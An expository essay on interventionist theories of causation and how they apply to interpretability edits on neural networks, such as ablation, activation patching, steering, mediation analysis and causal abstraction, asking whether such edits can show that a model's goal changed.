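# Interventionist causation and neural networks: can an edit be shown to change a model's goal?

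## Causes, interventions and the parts of a network

Interventionism is the view that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Its best-known versions come from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and statisticians, econometricians and medical researchers use similar reasoning when they design experiments. In recent years researchers have applied the idea to artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots. They change some of the numbers inside a network while it runs, observe how its behaviour changes, and conclude that a certain part produces a certain behaviour or that an edit changed the system's goal. Whether these conclusions follow depends on whether the edits count as interventions in Woodward's or Pearl's sense, which is much narrower than making any change at all.

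The standard illustration is the barometer. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings on a storm. A low reading is therefore good evidence that a storm is coming, but nobody can start or stop a storm by turning the needle. According to Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, this is why the reading does not explain the storm.

The phrase "in the right way" needs a definition. An earlier version of the theory, published by the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price in 1993, relied on free action. On their account, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward shows why freedom is not enough. Suppose an experimenter looks up the atmospheric pressure each morning and freely chooses to set the dial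 to match. The dial still goes up and down with the weather, even though the experimenter sets it freely and it has no influence on storms. The experimenter needs an intervention, which is a change to one variable that can affect a second variable only through the first. A natural process with the right causal history also counts as an intervention, so an interventionist can accept that friction between continental plates causes earthquakes even though nobody can move the plates.

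### Structural equations and the do-operator

Pearl makes the idea precise with a structural causal model, a set of equations, one per variable, each stating how that variable's direct causes fix its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a homely example, a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

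The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each equation reads in one direction only, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right, unlike the equations taught in school. If the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, then the flame is 3 and the meat is well done.

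Intervening on the flame means deleting its equation and writing "Flame = 1" in its place. (In the backyard, this might mean lighting some kerosene with a match.) The other equations stay the same. Solving the new set gives a gas level of 3, a flame of 1 and rare meat. The intervention changes the meat, which is an effect of the flame, but not the knob, which is one of its causes.

Pearl writes do(Flame = 1) for this replacement, and uses the do-operator to distinguish two easily confused probabilities. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that someone has observed X to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y given that an intervention has set X to x. The same encyclopedia entry gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability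 is 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines, but the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats one and about 0.12 on days when she does not. If an intervention determines whether she eats a banana, regardless of her potassium level, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. The intervention cuts the link from potassium to bananas, which removes the correlation between bananas and migraines.

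### Woodward's four conditions

The do-operator does not specify how X gets its new value. Woodward represents that process as a further variable, I, which has its own causes and effects. He always defines an intervention for a pair of variables, so I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, and it has to meet four conditions.

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on whatever normally determines it.
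- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves unchanged every cause of Y that does not lie on the path from I through X to Y.

Researchers who want to know whether a higher income keeps parolees from reoffending might pick some at random and pay them a regular sum. This breaches M1, because the parolees' incomes still depend on savings, job training and help from relatives as well as on the payment. An intervention that adds one cause among several in this way is called a soft intervention. Soft interventions often provide good evidence. In this study, the payments are random, so they are unrelated to the other causes of reoffending. Sometimes a soft intervention is the only kind available.

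The placebo effect violates M2. A doctor gives patients a useless drug, and being treated makes them feel better. The doctor caused them to take the drug, and taking it is now correlated with recovery, but the benefit came through a different causal route. A manipulation that changes its target and also affects the outcome by another route is usually called a fat-handed intervention.

An experimenter who sets the barometer dial after checking the pressure violates M3, because the pressure causes the setting and also causes the storm independently of the dial.

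M4 can be illustrated with a plant whose height depends on fertilizer and water, an example Woodward uses for other purposes. A gardener who delivers extra fertilizer dissolved in extra water has changed two causes of height, so the growth that follows cannot be attributed to the fertilizer. This overlaps with M2, because the water is also a second route from the gardener to the plant. Woodward's 1997 version of the conditions goes further and rules out any correlation between I and other causes of Y, whatever the reason for it. He added this clause because he thinks two things can be correlated without any causal connection between them. For example, the gardener's fertilizing days might coincide with sunny ones by accident, which would spoil the experiment just as much.

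The 1997 paper also requires that an intervention not alter how Y depends on its other causes. A change to X that also rewires the rest of the system therefore doesn't qualify. This requirement will matter a good deal for networks.

Critics have long complained that the account is circular, because its conditions use the word "cause" to explain what causes are. Woodward concedes that the conditions cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but he argues that the circle is not vicious. To check whether I is an intervention, a researcher needs to know how I works and what else affects Y, but does not need to know already whether X affects Y. Testing some causal claims therefore means assuming others. Anyone who experiments on a complicated system needs grounds other than a change in the outcome for believing that the manipulation had no side effects.

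### Modularity and invariance

A causal model is modular if one can alter each of its equations without altering the others. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, illustrate this with a garden hose. Turning on the hose wets the ground, and it has no effect on the way in which rain wets the ground. In a model with probabilities, the joint distribution of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

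P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(x_N | causes of x_N)

In a modular system, an intervention on one variable replaces one of the N factors and leaves the others unchanged. Lange and Kording note that Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions, requires modularity. They add that the assumption of modularity has critics, chiefly the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who denies that many real systems satisfy it.

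Invariance is the degree to which a relation keeps holding under interventions and changes in background conditions. Nearly every generalization survives some changes. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true when the weather changes, for example. But putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime, so the generalization fails under interventions on which coins are in the pocket, and Woodward does not count it as explanatory. The relation between fertilizer and plant height is more invariant. An equation may correctly give the extra growth for modest changes in the dose, though it breaks down if the dose is enormous or someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. Woodward thinks the equation still explains growth within the range where it holds, even if nobody knows exactly where that range ends.

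Laws in physics also hold only within limits. Hooke's law, that the force from a spring is proportional to its extension, fails when the spring is stretched too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) contrasts it with Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation, which holds for a much wider range of masses and distances but also fails where the effects of general relativity become important. Causal relations differ in the range of background conditions under which they hold, as well as in the range of interventions on the cause itself. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with different diets, surroundings and demographic characteristics, so the relation is broader than a laboratory effect that occurs in only one strain of mouse.

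A relation can be invariant under one range of changes but not under a wider one, so a report that X causes Y is incomplete until it gives some idea of the range. The size of an effect can also depend on circumstances. Woodward measures the effect of a change in X as the difference between the values Y takes under two interventions that set X to different values against the same background. Unless the system is linear, that difference may change with the background.

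### Two systems that fit the same data

A small piece of algebra shows what interventions add to observation. Let three measured variables obey

Y = 2X + U
Z = X + 3Y + V

where U and V stand for everything outside the model that affects Y and Z. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = X + 3(2X + U) + V, or Z = 7X + 3U + V. If W is short for 3U + V, there is now a rival pair:

Y = 2X + U
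Z = 7X + W

The two pairs have exactly the same solutions and imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z, so more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. An intervention on X will not distinguish them either. Raising X by 1 in the original system raises Y by 2 and Z by 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. In the rewritten system, it raises Z by 7 in a single step.

An intervention on Y can distinguish the two systems. Suppose we raise Y by 1 and leave X, U and V alone. The original system predicts that Z will rise by 3. The rewritten system predicts that Z will not change, because Y no longer appears in the equation for Z. If Z rises by 3, the rewritten system has the wrong causal structure, despite its perfect fit.

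W contains U, so the outside influences on Y and Z vary together in the rewritten system. An analyst who assumed that such influences are always independent could have ruled out that system from observational data alone. But the assumption is itself causal, since it amounts to saying that Y and Z share no unmeasured cause. Lange and Kording call it a "convenient fiction" for real-world systems.

The example also shows modularity. Suppose the original system is the true one, and someone changes the mechanism from X to Y so that the 2 becomes a 4. The coefficients in the equation for Z remain 1 and 3. In the rewritten system, the same change alters both equations, because the 7 was 1 + 3 × 2 and is now 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. The rewritten system therefore lacks what Woodward calls coefficient invariance. He argues that among models that fit the same data, at most one has both this property and equations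 that keep their form under interventions. Two accounts of what goes on inside a neural network can likewise agree on everything the network does when left alone but disagree about what an edit would do.

### Which interventions are possible

Woodward distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A setting intervention assigns a value to a variable, even if no process could produce that value. Replacing the variable's equation with a number is enough. A possibility-constrained intervention must also be possible in some stated, non-trivial sense.

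His test case is the claim that the moon's gravitational attraction causes the tides. Setting interventions raise no difficulty here, because Newton's theory gives different tides if the attraction is half its present strength, however that came about. The difficulty arises if the intervention has to be something that could happen. Weakening the moon's pull on the oceans would require moving the moon, perhaps by dragging another massive body past it, and that body would also pull on the oceans. This would breach M2, as in the placebo problem. Quite possibly no physical process could change the moon's attraction and nothing else that affects the tides.

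Woodward can still say that the moon causes the tides. He counts the intervention as possible because Newtonian theory describes it coherently and reliably predicts what would follow. His constraint is therefore weak, but it does exclude some cases. For example, a variable might have the values "kitten" and "lizard", with an equation connecting it to warm or cold blood. On the setting approach, being a kitten causes warm blood, because one can set the variable to either value and read off the result. On the constrained approach, it does not count as a cause, because there is no coherent idea of changing one and the same animal from a kitten into a lizard. A more serious example comes from physics, where a law relates the spins of two entangled particles. The setting approach seems to imply that one spin causes the other. Most physicists deny this because nobody can use one particle to control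 its partner, and the constrained approach is compatible with their view.

Woodward leans towards the constrained notion but admits that its sense of "possible" is hard to state clearly. Much of the dispute about neural networks depends on which of the two notions a researcher has in mind, because interventions are easy to make on a computer.

### Activations, features and edits

Neuroscientists face the barometer problem when they study living brains. *When Two Become One*, a paper on the causal analysis of brain activity, describes two neurons, one of which tends to respond just after the other fires. The first may drive the second, or both may receive the same input from elsewhere. The obvious test is to force the first neuron to fire and see what the second does, which takes delicate equipment in a living brain but only a line of code in an artificial network.

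An artificial neural network is a calculation done in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input, so it varies with the input.

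Language models mostly follow a design called the transformer. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it carries along a vector that is often thousands of numbers long. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite the stream but adds to it:

new stream = old stream + what the layer computed

A layer's contribution can also draw on the streams of earlier tokens. Because each layer only adds to the stream, what layer 3 contributes is still available to layer 30, as is everything the layers in between have computed from it. A change at one point therefore has many routes to the output.

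Single numbers in the stream seldom mean anything on their own, so researchers look for features, which are properties that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. They often model a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations, and measure how strongly it is present by how far the activation reaches along that direction. Many believe that networks store more features than there are dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some of them overlap. In a simple example, three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Moving the activation one unit along the first direction lowers the readings on the other two by half a unit each. The overlaps can be far smaller in thousands of dimensions, and researchers disagree about how much they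 matter.

Four kinds of edit are common. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing it with zero or with its average. In patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves an activation from one run and inserts it at the same place in the other. For example, the researcher might insert an activation from a sentence about Paris into the same sentence about Rome and check whether the model now answers "France". In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, usually at every step while the model generates text. A weight edit changes the network's parameters, which changes the computation on every later input.

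These edits correspond to different operations in the theory. Ablating a whole component or patching a whole activation replaces the computed value with a chosen one, much as the do-operator does. Steering adds to an activation that still depends on everything the earlier layers computed, just as a parolee's income still depends on savings and relatives. Under the wording of M1, steering is therefore a soft intervention. A weight edit replaces the rule that computes a value, but the value still varies with the input. In Lange and Kording's notation, this is an intervention on a mechanism. These classifications do not yet show that an edit meets M2 or M4. Known complications include self-repair, in which later components compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one.

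Researchers also tend to draw conclusions about different variables from the ones they edit. A researcher edits a vector in layer 12 and then writes about a goal variable or a belief variable, meaning a hypothesised internal variable for what the system pursues or for how it takes its situation to be. Newton's theory lets us work out what would happen if the moon's attraction alone were different, but no theory of comparable standing lets us do this for a model's goal. Suppose a language model that books flights used to choose the cheapest fare, and chooses the fastest route after researchers add a vector to its activations. The edit may have changed what the model pursues, or only what it believes about the fares, or only which answer it tends to print.

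There are three positions on that question. The most confident is that every network meets the interventionist assumptions by construction, because a network is a set of equations that anyone can alter one at a time. Another is that the assumptions must hold for a higher-level description, the one with words like "goal" and "belief", and that researchers have to show this case by case. The sceptical position is that the assumptions fail.

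## The view that every network meets the assumptions by construction

The most confident of the three positions starts from the fact that anyone studying a trained network already has its equations, because the network is a computer program. Economists who want to know how interest rates affect investment, by contrast, have to guess at the equations and test the guess against data. Nothing outside the program affects the network's calculation, and two runs on the same input give the same numbers, apart from rounding differences. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab write that such models give us "ground-truth knowledge of the causal relationships between all their components".

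Turning a network into a structural causal model takes little more than relabelling. Each unit becomes a variable, the units that feed into it are its direct causes, and the formula that computes it is its structural equation. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, call the translation trivial and prove that it works for any feedforward network (one without loops). Average effects also require probabilities, which come from the inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic problems or film reviews.

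Several familiar difficulties then disappear. Two sets of equations may fit the same observations, but here anyone can look up which set the computer runs. Researchers who infer a causal graph from correlations rely on faithfulness, the assumption that the effects of one variable on another along different paths do not cancel out. That assumption is unnecessary here because the code specifies the graph.

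### A small network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + 2·h2

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. On the input (3, 1), h1 is 4, h2 is 2 and y is 8. If a researcher sets h2 to 0, y falls to 4 and h1 stays at 4.

This edit meets M1 because it deletes the equation for h2. On the input (5, 1), h2 would normally be 4, but under the edit it is still 0. The edit meets M2 because it overwrites only the value of h2 and can affect y only through that value, so the whole drop in y came through h2.

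M3 depends partly on the researcher. If they set h2 to 0 only when x1 is large, the input influences both their decision and, through h1, the value of y. Comparing edited runs with unedited ones would then repeat the mistake of the experimenter who sets the barometer to match the weather. The remedy is to run the network twice on the same input, with and without the edit. This takes care of M4 as well, since the two runs differ only in h2 and whatever depends on it. Even an accidental correlation with some other cause of y is impossible. (Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the researcher should compare the probabilities from which the program picks.)

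Modularity holds too, because the edit leaves the equations for h1 and y unchanged. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that, as a consequence, interventions on two different variables give the same result in either order. For example, y is 1 whether h1 is set to 1 before or after h2 is set to 0.

The edit can also actually be made, unlike weakening the moon's pull, because a computer makes it every time someone runs the experiment. A researcher could also set h2 to −1, a value that no input produces. What such forced values show about normal operation is a separate question.

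According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, so they merely reproduce the network's architecture. This objection is fair if the only question is whether one unit affects another, but the size of the effect varies with the input. Ablating h2 lowers y by 4 on the input (3, 1) but doesn't change y on (1, 3), where h2 is already 0. Although the code determines all these effects, nobody can work them out by reading it when the network has billions of weights.

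### Which variable an edit sets

A researcher who has the network's equations must still choose the variables. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that one can remove all the hidden units by substitution. The small network becomes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), which behaves identically but has no h2 to intervene on. In real networks it is easy to choose the wrong variables, often because of residual connections.

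In a toy network, the residual stream is a single number that starts at 5. Layer 1 adds 2, making 7. Layer 2 adds ReLU(stream − 4), which is 3, so the total is 10. If a researcher sets layer 1's contribution to 0, layer 2 receives 5 and adds 1, so the total is 6. If the researcher instead sets the running sum after layer 1 to 0, layer 2 adds nothing and the total is 0. Someone might describe either edit as "ablating layer 1". Both are proper interventions, but on different variables, and they reduce the total by 4 and 10 respectively. The second edit has a larger effect because it also removes the 5 that was in the stream before layer 1.

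Normalisation causes a subtler problem, because editing one number in the stream can change what a layer reads for the others. Before a layer reads the stream, most transformers rescale the vector by some measure of its overall size. In the simple case where that measure is the vector's length, a stream of (3, 4) has length 5, so the layer reads (0.6, 0.8). Setting the 3 to 0 reduces the length to 4, so the layer reads (0, 1). The edit changed only the first number in the stream, but the second number the layer reads has risen by a quarter.

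This does not violate M2 if the claim is about the first coordinate of the stream, because the rescaling is one of that coordinate's effects. But if the claim is about the first number as the layer reads it, the edit is fat-handed and violates M2, because it also affects the output through the second number. Editing after the rescaling avoids the problem.

Weights need even more care, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token position. Suppose the small network processes two tokens, with inputs (3, 1) and (5, 1) and outputs 8 and 14. Setting h2 to 0 at the first token changes the outputs to 4 and 14. Changing the weight in front of h2 from 2 to 0 changes them to 4 and 6. Both edits give the same output at the first token, but the activation edit replaces a single equation, while the weight edit changes one at each token.

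A weight edit can still count as an intervention, but the causal graph has to include the weight as a variable, with an arrow to each place where the network uses it. When a model writes an answer of several hundred words, the program uses the edited weight again for each new token, and the earlier words become part of the input for the later ones. Changing the weight is a clean intervention on the weight but a fat-handed one on the computation at the first token, because the change also affects later output through the computation at the second token.

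Chattopadhyay and colleagues deal with a similar complication in recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves. The graph of such a network would contain loops and might not determine a unique probability distribution, so they unfold it in time, giving each step its own copy of every unit. A language model generating text needs to be unfolded in the same way. To define an edit to "the activation in layer 12", the researcher then has to specify the step, and steering at every step is a series of interventions.

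### Causal mediation analysis

The main method built on this view is causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of an input change on the output passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of changing a review from positive to negative. The natural indirect effect is the part of the effect that passes through the mediator, and the natural direct effect is the part that passes through other pathways.

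The method came from statistics, and in studies of people it needs strong assumptions. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, used it to estimate how much of a drop in the quality scores of people's documents was due to the documents' length, and on one task the estimate was about a third. The estimate relies on the assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both length and quality, which "may not hold", according to the paper. A more fundamental problem is that nobody can observe what a participant would have written under the new working method at the length they would have chosen under the old one.

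In a network, that observation takes one extra run. Changing the small network's input from (1, 1) to (3, 1) raises y from 2 to 8. The extra run uses the input (3, 1) but sets h2 to 0, its value on (1, 1), which is the same procedure as activation patching. The result is 4, so 4 of the rise of 6 came through h2 and the other 2 through h1.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's popularity in language-model research to a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues, who scored individual neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between token positions) by their indirect effects. In one application, they studied gender bias by changing a pronoun in the prompt and measuring which components carried the effect. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used three runs to study how models recall facts: a clean run, a run with a corrupted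 prompt, and a corrupted run in which they restored one internal state from the clean run. If restoring a state brought back the right answer, they credited that state with a large indirect effect.

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) calls the method part of the standard toolbox and applies the three runs to a model that handles speech. The experiments have also become more targeted. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses prompts that pair items with attributes and then ask about one item, roughly as in "Ann apple, Bob plum, Ann". A second prompt reverses the order of the pairs, but the right answer is still "apple". If a head carries the information "the answer is in the first pair", copying its output from the first prompt into the second should push the model towards "plum". The effect was concentrated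 in two heads of the model's first layer.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), published the same year, criticises what the method measures. It starts from the fact that the residual stream gives every component a bypass. Patching changes the component but not the bypass, and later non-linear steps combine the two. For example, suppose the small network's last equation becomes y = ReLU(h1 + 2·h2 − 5). The output is then 3 on (3, 1) and 0 on (1, 1). Inserting h2 from the (1, 1) run into the (3, 1) run lowers y from 3 to 0, an effect of 3. Inserting h2 from the (3, 1) run into the (1, 1) run raises y from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. The difference of 2 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of h2 depends on h1.

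Both procedures gave 4 with the original equation, and many researchers have treated them as interchangeable. *CausalPrune* (2026), which uses mediation analysis to decide which tokens a vision-language model can drop, writes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, citing an independence assumption. By its definitions, the direct effect in the modified network is 0 and the indirect effect is 1, but the total effect is 3. The sum is therefore 2 less than the total, and assuming independence does not correct this, because the two are equal only if there is no interaction.

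In real models the discrepancy can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both procedures on several tasks. On a grammar task where the two prompts differed by one word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On a task where the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, one head ranked first of 144 by one procedure and twelfth by the other.

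Effects do not add up across components either. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the circuit for this task cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 4.8 units, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads cut it by only 3.7. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly intervenes on sets of heads and neurons together, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that an exact search through all the sets is infeasible for large models.

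All of this is consistent with the view that networks meet the interventionist assumptions. The equations for the other components stayed the same throughout, and the interactions follow from those equations. But giving each head a single score is misleading, because a head's effect depends on the background. Woodward's way of measuring effects already allows for this by holding the background fixed.

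### From units to concepts

The view does support many causal claims of the form "on these inputs, changing this unit or layer in this way changes the output by this much." According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the quantity that mediation analysis estimates is uniquely determined, because the model and the intervention are fully specified. Researchers can also put error bars on the estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested circuits on the same name-completion task by restoring selected heads in a corrupted run. For a circuit of thirteen heads, 102 test runs were enough to certify, at 95 per cent confidence, that the circuit recovers at least 90 per cent of the normal behaviour on average.

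Yet three of those heads alone had an estimated recovery of 96.4 per cent, against 97.2 per cent for all thirteen. We cannot tell from a precise estimate of an effect which components make up "the mechanism", and Asiaee states that the method addresses only the estimation. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn when the input is 0 shows that both affect the output. In a network of realistic size, nobody knows in advance which edits would reveal which components matter.

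Claims about concepts go further beyond the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If replacing an activation changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. The experiment does not show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new attempts to get round the refusals.

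Showing that an edit changes a model's output doesn't establish what the edited directions represent, as an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model, illustrates. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) looked for directions in the activations that represent how authoritative a source is. Adding more directions to the edit strengthened its effect on questions about the colours of things, including questions about 24 subjects that weren't used to find the directions. But the added directions failed the comparison with controls fitted to shuffled authority labels, so there was no good reason to call them "authority".

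A goal is harder to identify than the authority of a source. Millière and Buckner remark in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a particular context. The program for the flight-booking model has a variable for every activation at every step, but no variable for the model's goal. Anyone who claims that an edit changed the goal has to add that variable and state which activations it stands for, and the code doesn't determine whether they chose the right ones.

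## The view that the assumptions must hold for a higher-level description

The flight-booking model can be described without mentioning activations. It has a goal and some beliefs about fares, which together determine which ticket it buys. This description is itself a small causal model, which the network may or may not implement. According to the second position, modularity has to hold only among the variables of this simpler model. A researcher must be able to change the goal without changing the beliefs or the rule by which the goal and beliefs determine the ticket, even if the underlying activations can't be changed independently of one another.

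The formal version of this idea is causal abstraction, a mapping from a detailed causal model to a simpler one under which interventions on both give matching results. A claim of causal abstraction can be false, unlike the claim that a network runs according to its own code, which is true of every network.

### The matching condition

Call the simpler model the algorithm. The mapping has two parts. One part, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. For example, it might translate any activation above 0.5 in a certain unit as "the text is in French". The other part, ω, translates edits to the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if, for every edit i in some agreed set,

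τ(network run with edit i) = algorithm run with intervention ω(i)

A researcher can edit the network, run it and translate the result into the terms of the higher-level description, or can translate the edit first and then run the higher-level algorithm. Both procedures must give the same result. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017 under the name "exact transformation".

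*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can satisfy the matching condition without revealing where in the network a given variable is. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern addressed this problem in 2019 by defining constructive abstraction, which sorts the network's units into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the remaining units. If the matching condition holds for such a grouping, the algorithm's variables are modular, because setting one group of units leaves the rules for the other groups unchanged. Atticus Geiger and colleagues then applied these definitions to neural networks.

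### An interchange intervention, step by step

The Stanford AI Lab explains the basic test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network always gets the sum right, and someone proposes that it works in two steps:

- S = x1 + x2
- y = S + x3

They also propose that a particular hidden unit, h, holds S.

The test needs two inputs, a base and a source. On the base (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gives S = 3 and y = 6. On the source (4, 5, 6), it gives S = 9 and y = 15. Inserting the source's S into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the hypothesis predicts that the network will output 12 when h is copied from the source run into the base run. This edit is activation patching, and it is called an interchange intervention when, as here, an algorithm predicts the exact result. An output of 6 would suggest that h has no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that h carries the whole total.

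An output of 12 is not enough to show that h holds x1 + x2. If h held x2 + x3 instead, the edit would insert 11, the network would add the base's 1, and the output would again be 12. The result is the same whichever two inputs h adds, because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. A source of (4, 5, 10) separates the two hypotheses, since the first predicts 12 and the second predicts 16.

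Researchers therefore test many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the edited network's output equals the algorithm's output under the matching intervention. A score of 1 means that every tested pair matched, and guessing on a yes-or-no task would score about 0.5. The measure is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a network can answer every question correctly and still score badly if it computes the answers differently from the algorithm.

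Real networks seldom keep one variable in one unit. Suppose the adding network has two hidden units and outputs their sum:

- u = x1 + x2 + 2·x3
- v = −x3
- y = u + v

On the same base and source, replacing u alone gives 18 and replacing v alone gives 3. Neither unit holds S, but u + 2v equals x1 + x2 on every input, and −v equals x3. If the researcher converts the activations to these new coordinates, replaces the first with its value from the source and converts back, then u becomes 15, v stays at −3 and the output is 12.

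This sort of recoding has made a difference in practice. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a task from animal psychology, in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, reports that the team could not find this algorithm in any grouping of the units, but found it after rotating the activations, which means describing the same vectors with new axes.

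Nobody can find such axes by hand in a vector of thousands of numbers, so a method called distributed alignment search trains the recoding. It keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts the recoding to make the edited outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The search optimizes the same agreement that researchers later report as evidence, so they compute the final score on pairs kept out of the training.

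### Changing a variable without changing what it consists of

A philosophical objection is that editing a higher-level variable violates some of these assumptions. Suppose two hidden units, p and q, jointly hold the sum of the first two numbers, so that S = p + q. S supervenes on p and q, meaning it cannot change unless at least one of them does. The units don't cause S, because S consists of them. If an edit raises S from 3 to 9, it must change p or q, which affect the output. Since S is not a cause of p or q, the route from the edit through the units to the output bypasses S. This violates M2. The edit also violates M4, because it doesn't hold other causes of the output fixed.

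The philosopher Michael Baumgartner raised this objection against Woodward from 2009 onwards, with mental states in place of S and brain states in place of the units. If he is right, every intervention on a higher-level variable is fat-handed, and no experiment of this kind could show that a belief or a goal causes anything.

Woodward replied by amending the conditions so that an intervention on X may also change the variables on which X supervenes, and a route to the outcome through those variables no longer counts as bypassing X. He argues that it only makes sense to control for things that could have stayed the same. In a drug trial, doctors should hold the patients' diet fixed, but it would make no sense to hold fixed the molecules that make up the drug.

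The amendment removes the blanket objection, but it needs a further condition, which is that a higher-level variable has a definite effect only if it makes no difference how the lower level realises a given value. Total cholesterol, a standard example from medicine, fails this condition. It is the sum of several kinds, including LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which does not. A treatment that raises the total by 20 points may be harmful or harmless depending on which kind it raises, so the effect of total cholesterol has no definite size.

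Causal abstraction already includes this requirement. Setting p and q to 4 and 5 and setting them to 0 and 9 both count as setting S to 9, so the matching condition requires the same output from both edits. If the network adds p, q and the third number, both edits give 12, which meets the condition. Interchange interventions check this only for combinations of p and q that some actual input produces.

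Baumgartner replies that the units alone would produce the same results, so the experiment provides no evidence that S has any causal effect of its own. This seems correct, but it matters more for the metaphysics of mind than for finding out whether setting S controls the output, for which the amendment works.

However, the amendment exempts only the units that make up the target variable. If the same units also help make up the model's belief about fares, an edit to the goal that disturbs the belief is still fat-handed. (Whether overlapping features allow a cleaner edit is a separate problem.) The amendment also assumes we know which units make up the variable. In the brain sciences this still has to be discovered, while in causal abstraction the mapping specifies it, so any error in the mapping carries over to the exemption.

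### Mappings that fit anything

The definitions so far place no limit on how complicated a recoding may be. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem earlier, arguing that if any correspondence between physical and computational states is enough for implementation, then almost any object implements almost any computation. Many philosophers replied that the correspondence must also preserve causal and counterfactual relations, as causal abstraction requires.

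Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is not enough. Given five assumptions, every neural network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with every algorithm for it, if the recoding can be any reversible function and the edits insert only values that arise from actual inputs. One assumption is that the network gives the right answers. The other four are mostly technical:

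- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in a layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

Roughly, the result holds because a sufficiently flexible recoding can identify each input from its activations, provided no two inputs produce the same activations. The recoding can then work out what value the algorithm's variable would have on that input and store this value in a separate coordinate. When a researcher swaps that coordinate's value, the reverse recoding produces activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The recoding therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond a unique label for each input.

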